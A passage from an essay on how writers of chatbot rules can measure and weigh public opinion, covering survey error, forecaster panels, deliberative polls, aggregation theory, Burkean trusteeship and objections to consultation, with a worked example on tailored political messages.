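Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the examples added to the spec in October 2026 have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A public survey using such examples would probably find high agreement, even among people who disagree about difficult cases.

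## What the evidence implies for people who write AI rules

People who write rules for a chatbot have to find out what the public wants, then decide how far the rules should follow it. Research on how well experts and elites predict public values helps mainly with the first task.

### Guessing compared with asking

If a company asks a simple random sample of *n* people about a rule, and a share *p* of them support it, the 95% margin of sampling error is

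1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way when opinion is evenly split. The politicians' estimates in the study by Walgrave and colleagues were off by about 18 points on average.

Real surveys can also be wrong because the people who reply may hold different views from those who don't. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people comes out 5 points too high because supporters of a rule are more willing to answer. The typical sampling error is 1.58 points, so the total error is about √(1.58² + 5²), or 5.24 points. By the formula used earlier for language models, the survey is worth 0.25 / 0.0524², or about 91 randomly chosen respondents. That is still more than a politician's guess, which was worth eight at most. Surveying 10,000 people with the same bias would raise the 91 only to 99.

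Surveying a badly chosen sample can remove this advantage. In the surveys on training data described earlier, Loakman and Lin's online volunteers were at least 15 points more likely than the UK public to want restrictions. Timing and wording may explain part of the difference, but a survey of volunteers could be about as wrong as a politician's guess.

A large company can afford to survey people about a whole constitution. The two constitutions that Huang and colleagues compared contained 95 ideas each. If each person answers 20 questions, a company needs 95 × 1,000 / 20 = 4,750 people to get 1,000 answers on every idea. Anthropic surveyed almost 52,000 Americans in late 2025. But writers also make many smaller decisions, such as how to phrase a refusal. They can't run a survey for each one, so they will still have to guess some of the time.

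### Which remedies have support

Past survey results are an excellent starting point where they exist, but the lay forecasters who saw one in the German contest on school spending made little use of it. Rule writers should start from the past result and adjust their prediction only for a reason they can state. For a new question, they could start from the average support for similar proposals, though this is a weaker guide.

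Good evidence supports averaging independent forecasts, and DellaVigna and Pope's results suggest that about five forecasters provide most of the benefit. Colleagues should write down their estimates before discussing them, and some forecasters should come from outside the company, because averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

The case for imagining oneself as the user is weaker, because doing so made marketing managers rely more on their own tastes. Picturing how opinions vary across a town helped Canadian politicians, but nobody has tested this on rules for AI.

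Using concrete cases is a plausible approach, but it is less well tested. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI rules with law, where judges clarify a general rule by applying it to one case after another. It cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that rule-makers can't foresee every situation or know exactly what they will want when a new one arises. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough. But this is one company's report about agreement among colleagues, and it doesn't show that cases help them predict what outsiders want.

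Cases are more informative when people also explain their choices. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer and asks what the two words mean. A rater preferred the longer response because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, a rule-writer might conclude that people like detail.

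Asking people about specific cases can also miss what matters most. Bell and colleagues found that people who explained their choices between responses mostly wrote about directness and helpfulness. People who described their general values for AI wrote more about fairness and safety, which seldom come up in ordinary chats. The researchers drafted a constitution from both the explanations and the general values, and survey participants strongly preferred it to one inferred from choices alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the general values. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on standard tests.

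A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, estimates what people prefer after they have learned about an issue and discussed it. A random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again, which gives the estimate. A second random group should answer both surveys without the discussion, to show how much opinion would have changed anyway.

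Deliberation is a poor way to find out what the public thinks now. If 60% of people support a rule but only 45% of participants do after discussing it, a company that reports the lower figure as public opinion understates current support by 15 points. Deliberation is more useful for subjects that few people have thought about, including much of what goes into a model spec.

It is unclear whether deliberation would produce settled answers about chatbots. In IDinsight's 2025 pilots, extra time and explanation did not make people's answers about saving lives more consistent. Whoever writes the briefing material can also influence the result. Deliberative events are expensive, so they tend to be small, and with 200 participants the margin of sampling error is about 7 percentage points.

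### Scoring the writers' predictions

A company that already plans a public survey can take five inexpensive steps to find out how well its staff understand the public.

1. The company writes 40 questions, each describing a request and a possible response from the chatbot, and fixes the wording.
2. Twenty people who write or approve the rules privately record their own answer to each question and estimate what percentage of the public will agree.
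3. Twenty members of the public, who will not take part in the survey, make the same estimates. Researchers also ask a language model for percentages, preferably one from another company, since the company's own model may repeat its assumptions.
4. An outside organisation stores all the predictions, then puts the questions to a random sample of 1,000 people. It asks some of them again two weeks later to see how often people change their answers.
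5. The outside organisation scores the predictions and publishes the results, including the embarrassing ones.

At half a minute per question, the estimates would take each person about 20 minutes. The table shows invented results for four questions, as the percentage of people who agree.

| Should the chatbot… | Staff's own view | Staff forecast | Lay forecast | Model forecast | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
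| write a one-sided speech for a candidate on request? | 85 | 70 | 55 | 66 | 62 |
| tailor a political message to a named person? | 10 | 27 | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| give a personal view on abortion if asked? | 10 | 30 | 38 | 20 | 24 |
| mention the other side in a one-sided essay? | 35 | 45 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Average distance from the public | 24.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | |

The staff's own views are 24.5 points from the public's on average, but their forecasts of the public's views are off by 12 points, so they know that their views are unusual. Their forecasts are also more accurate than always answering 50%, which misses by 18 points. But the lay panel and the model are more accurate than the staff.

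The questions call for different responses. On speeches for candidates, the staff's views differ from the public's by 23 points, but their predictions of the public's views are off by only 8, so they mostly know that they disagree. On one-sided essays, the staff correctly expect the public to be more in favor of mentioning the other side than they are, but they predict a difference of only 10 points when it is 35. If they chose the default for these essays by guessing what most users want, they would choose the wrong one.

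An average of 20 forecasts usually beats a single forecast, so for a fair test the researchers should compare the staff's average with the average of an equally large lay panel, and individual staff with individual lay people. They should also check for projection by comparing the estimates of staff who agree with a statement with those of staff who don't.

Four questions are too few to rank the forecasters. Suppose the difference between the staff's error and the lay panel's error has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. With 40 questions, the margin of error on the average difference would be 1.96 × 10 / √40, or about 3 points. Politicians' lead over citizens was roughly that size, so a company would need more than 40 questions to detect such a lead reliably.

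The results would show which topics are worth paying to survey. If the staff's guesses are usually off by 5 points on style and by 20 on politics, they can keep guessing about style and survey the public only about politics.

### Rules that follow measured preferences

Even if writers knew exactly what people value, they would still have to decide whose values the rules should follow. On political persuasion, for example, OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has the assistant give both sides by default when a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant argues for taxes. But it must refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and neither users nor developers can override this.

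Suppose another company is deciding whether its chatbot should, by default, write political messages tailored to a particular person. In a good survey, 55% of people say it should and 45% say it shouldn't.

One position is that the rule should follow this result. People know what they want from a chatbot better than its makers do, and counting everyone equally keeps a few employees from imposing their own tastes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out a more formal argument, which they go on to criticise. It uses a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the AI system, has consistent preferences that a number called utility can represent. Suppose also that the system must prefer one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility for an outcome *x* has to be a weighted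 sum of people's utilities:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who had an equal chance of becoming anybody would count everybody's interests equally.

Adding up people's gains and losses can give a different answer from counting votes. If each of the 55 supporters in a group of 100 would gain 1 unit from tailored messages and each of the 45 opponents would lose 2, the total is 55 − 90 = −35, so by this method the chatbot should refuse. A yes-or-no survey doesn't measure the size of these gains and losses, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences without making further moral judgements.

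They also warn that a survey may measure the wrong preference. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this doesn't mean they think a company should offer one. Likewise, people who would like help persuading a brother may not want strangers to get the same help persuading them.

Accurate prediction matters a great deal to anyone who holds this position and has to guess, because a wrong guess about the majority produces the wrong rule. But surveys can largely replace guessing. If 55% of the population supports a rule, a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people has less than a one in a thousand chance of showing a majority against it.

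### Rules that follow considered preferences

People sometimes want things because they are misinformed or haven't thought about the consequences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers the proposal that an AI system should do what a person would want if they were rational and informed. This would avoid many mistakes while still starting from the person's own aims.

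In the test case, the company might bring together a random group of citizens to hear from campaigners, election officials and voters who have received tailored messages. If support for helping falls from 55% to 40%, the chatbot should refuse, even though most people currently want it to help.

Gabriel points out that someone can be fully informed and still want to harm themselves or others, so rules that follow people's informed preferences may need further limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people can change their values without becoming better informed. Someone may get used to bad conditions and stop wanting more, or drift into new tastes. A chatbot that persuades people politically makes this problem worse, because it can change the preferences its rules are supposed to follow.

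Basing AI rules on what people would conclude after deliberation requires the most difficult predictions. Only a few people can take part in a deliberation, so the rule writers have to guess what everyone else would conclude, and on most questions nobody will have deliberated at all. Writers may be tempted to assume that people would agree with them if they understood the issue.

The company can test that assumption by recording its staff's forecast before the deliberation. If the staff predict that support for tailored messages will fall to 20% and it falls only to 40%, their reasons were less convincing than they thought.

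### Writers as trustees

A trustee makes decisions in other people's interests without having to follow their instructions. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that their wishes should have "great weight" with him and that he should always put their interests before his own. But he would not accept binding instructions, saying that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgment."

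Burke argued that lawmaking depends on reason and judgement, so discussion should come before decision. He saw no sense in having members of Parliament debate a question that people 300 miles away had already decided without hearing the arguments. He also thought a member served the whole nation and should not help his own constituents at the expense of everyone else.

The staff of an AI company could make a similar case, since they see test results and reports of misuse that survey respondents don't. They might refuse to allow tailored political messages even if most users want them, because the people who receive the messages are not the ones asking for them. OpenAI says it bans such messages partly out of caution as its models become more persuasive. This makes the people who write the rules trustees, but not the model, because OpenAI does not want its models to use their own view of what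 is good for society to decide which instructions to obey.

Burke's voters could vote him out, but chatbot users can't vote out the people who write AI rules. According to the editor of *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke had displeased his voters so much by 1780 that he could not have won again, and he withdrew. He stayed in Parliament because a patron gave him a safe seat elsewhere. Chatbot users can switch to another chatbot, but that option doesn't protect non-users who receive manipulative messages.

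Explaining a rule offers some protection if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models. GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 79% on average for following its developer's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. A trustee should therefore publish how the model behaves as well as how it is meant to behave.

Trustees can overrule public opinion, so predicting it accurately matters less for them than for people who promise to follow it. But they still have to predict what will be good for people, and the research on illness and disability shows how wrong such predictions can be. They should also know how many people they are overruling. In the paternalism experiment, the most patient participants often restricted more people than they realised. A company that thinks 10% of the public object to its rule, when 55% do, may see little need to explain it.

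### A fair procedure among people who disagree

Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, doubts that finding the true moral theory would solve the problem. Reasonable people would still disagree, and whoever built the theory into AI would impose it on those who disagree. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair and considers three ways to find them.

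The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, as many do with basic human rights. Such agreement can be shallow. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Most people would agree that a chatbot should not manipulate voters, but they might disagree about whether a message that mentions a voter's children is manipulation.

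Another approach is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a campaigner, a lonely voter who is easy to frighten, or a candidate with no money. One person might allow general political arguments and ban messages that exploit someone's fears. Another might allow all tailored messages, because these messages could help poor candidates compete with rich ones.

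The third approach is to discuss the options and vote. Voting has its own problems, which social choice theorists have studied since the eighteenth century. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three possible rules for tailored messages.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Allow | Allow with a label | Refuse |
| Group B | Allow with a label | Refuse | Allow |
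| Group C | Refuse | Allow | Allow with a label |

Two of the three groups prefer allowing the messages without a label to allowing them with one, two prefer allowing them with a label to refusal, and two prefer refusal to allowing them without a label. Because every option loses to another, if people vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, whoever chooses the order can make any of the three win.

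Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards for its particular role. An assistant, for example, should serve its user within limits that protect others. They want the company to be able to justify these standards to everyone involved, and they suggest that some people should sometimes have more say than others. Copyright holders, for instance, might be able to veto the copying of their work. In the test case, the people who receive tailored messages would have to take part in the negotiation, and perhaps have a veto too.

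If the affected people meet and decide, the writers don't have to predict the result. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow for standards that people *would* agree to, because real negotiations are slow and expensive. A writer then has to imagine what everyone would accept, and may project their own values just as they would when guessing the result of a poll. The veil of ignorance has the same weakness.

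### Objections to consulting the public

Majorities can be unjust. Gabriel notes that past societies accepted serious injustices, and that people today may be making similar mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who miss antisemitic tropes, so a model trained on their ratings causes harm. Knowing such a majority's opinion perfectly would only help a company reproduce it. Basic rights that no vote can override would limit the damage, as would giving more weight to the people a rule might hurt. But the writers who choose those rights can be wrong too, which is a reason to publish their arguments and let outsiders challenge them.

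Other majorities are misinformed. Deliberation may help correct factual mistakes, but it is less likely to help when people understand the facts and care about different things.

A global average may suit nobody. If half the world wants a chatbot to be very frank about politics (8 on a scale from 0 to 10) and the other half wants it to be very reserved (2), the average is 5. Separate rules for each country would fit better, but they require much larger surveys. OpenAI's study of about 1,000 people included roughly 667 from 18 countries outside the United States, or about 37 per country. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Gabriel adds that local majorities may support oppressive practices, so some limits should apply everywhere.

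Users can change some defaults in their settings. Suppose that 60% of users like the default and 40% want something else. If half of the dissatisfied users change the setting, the share who get what they want rises to 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80%. Accurately predicting what users want then matters less, though it still matters for people who never open the settings. Settings work well for tone or length, which mainly affect the user. They can't settle whether the chatbot should write a tailored political message, because the recipient doesn't control the sender's settings. Users may not control every setting either. For example, OpenAI generally lets developers make the assistant argue for one side of a political issue, and notes that the user may not know.

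Consultation can also make a company's rules look legitimate without giving the public any power. OpenAI, for example, collects public feedback but keeps the final decision. Companies usually choose the questions and participants and decide which results to adopt. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can make principles binding in a way that good arguments alone can't, because people have endorsed them. That reasoning hardly applies if the company would have adopted the same rules whatever people said.

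A company could give the public some power over its rules by announcing before a survey which rules the result will decide, and by letting an outside body choose some of the questions. For the other rules, it could publish each popular proposal it rejects and explain why, as OpenAI did for two proposals. It could also report how often its rules changed when staff and the public disagreed, so that people can see how much their answers counted.
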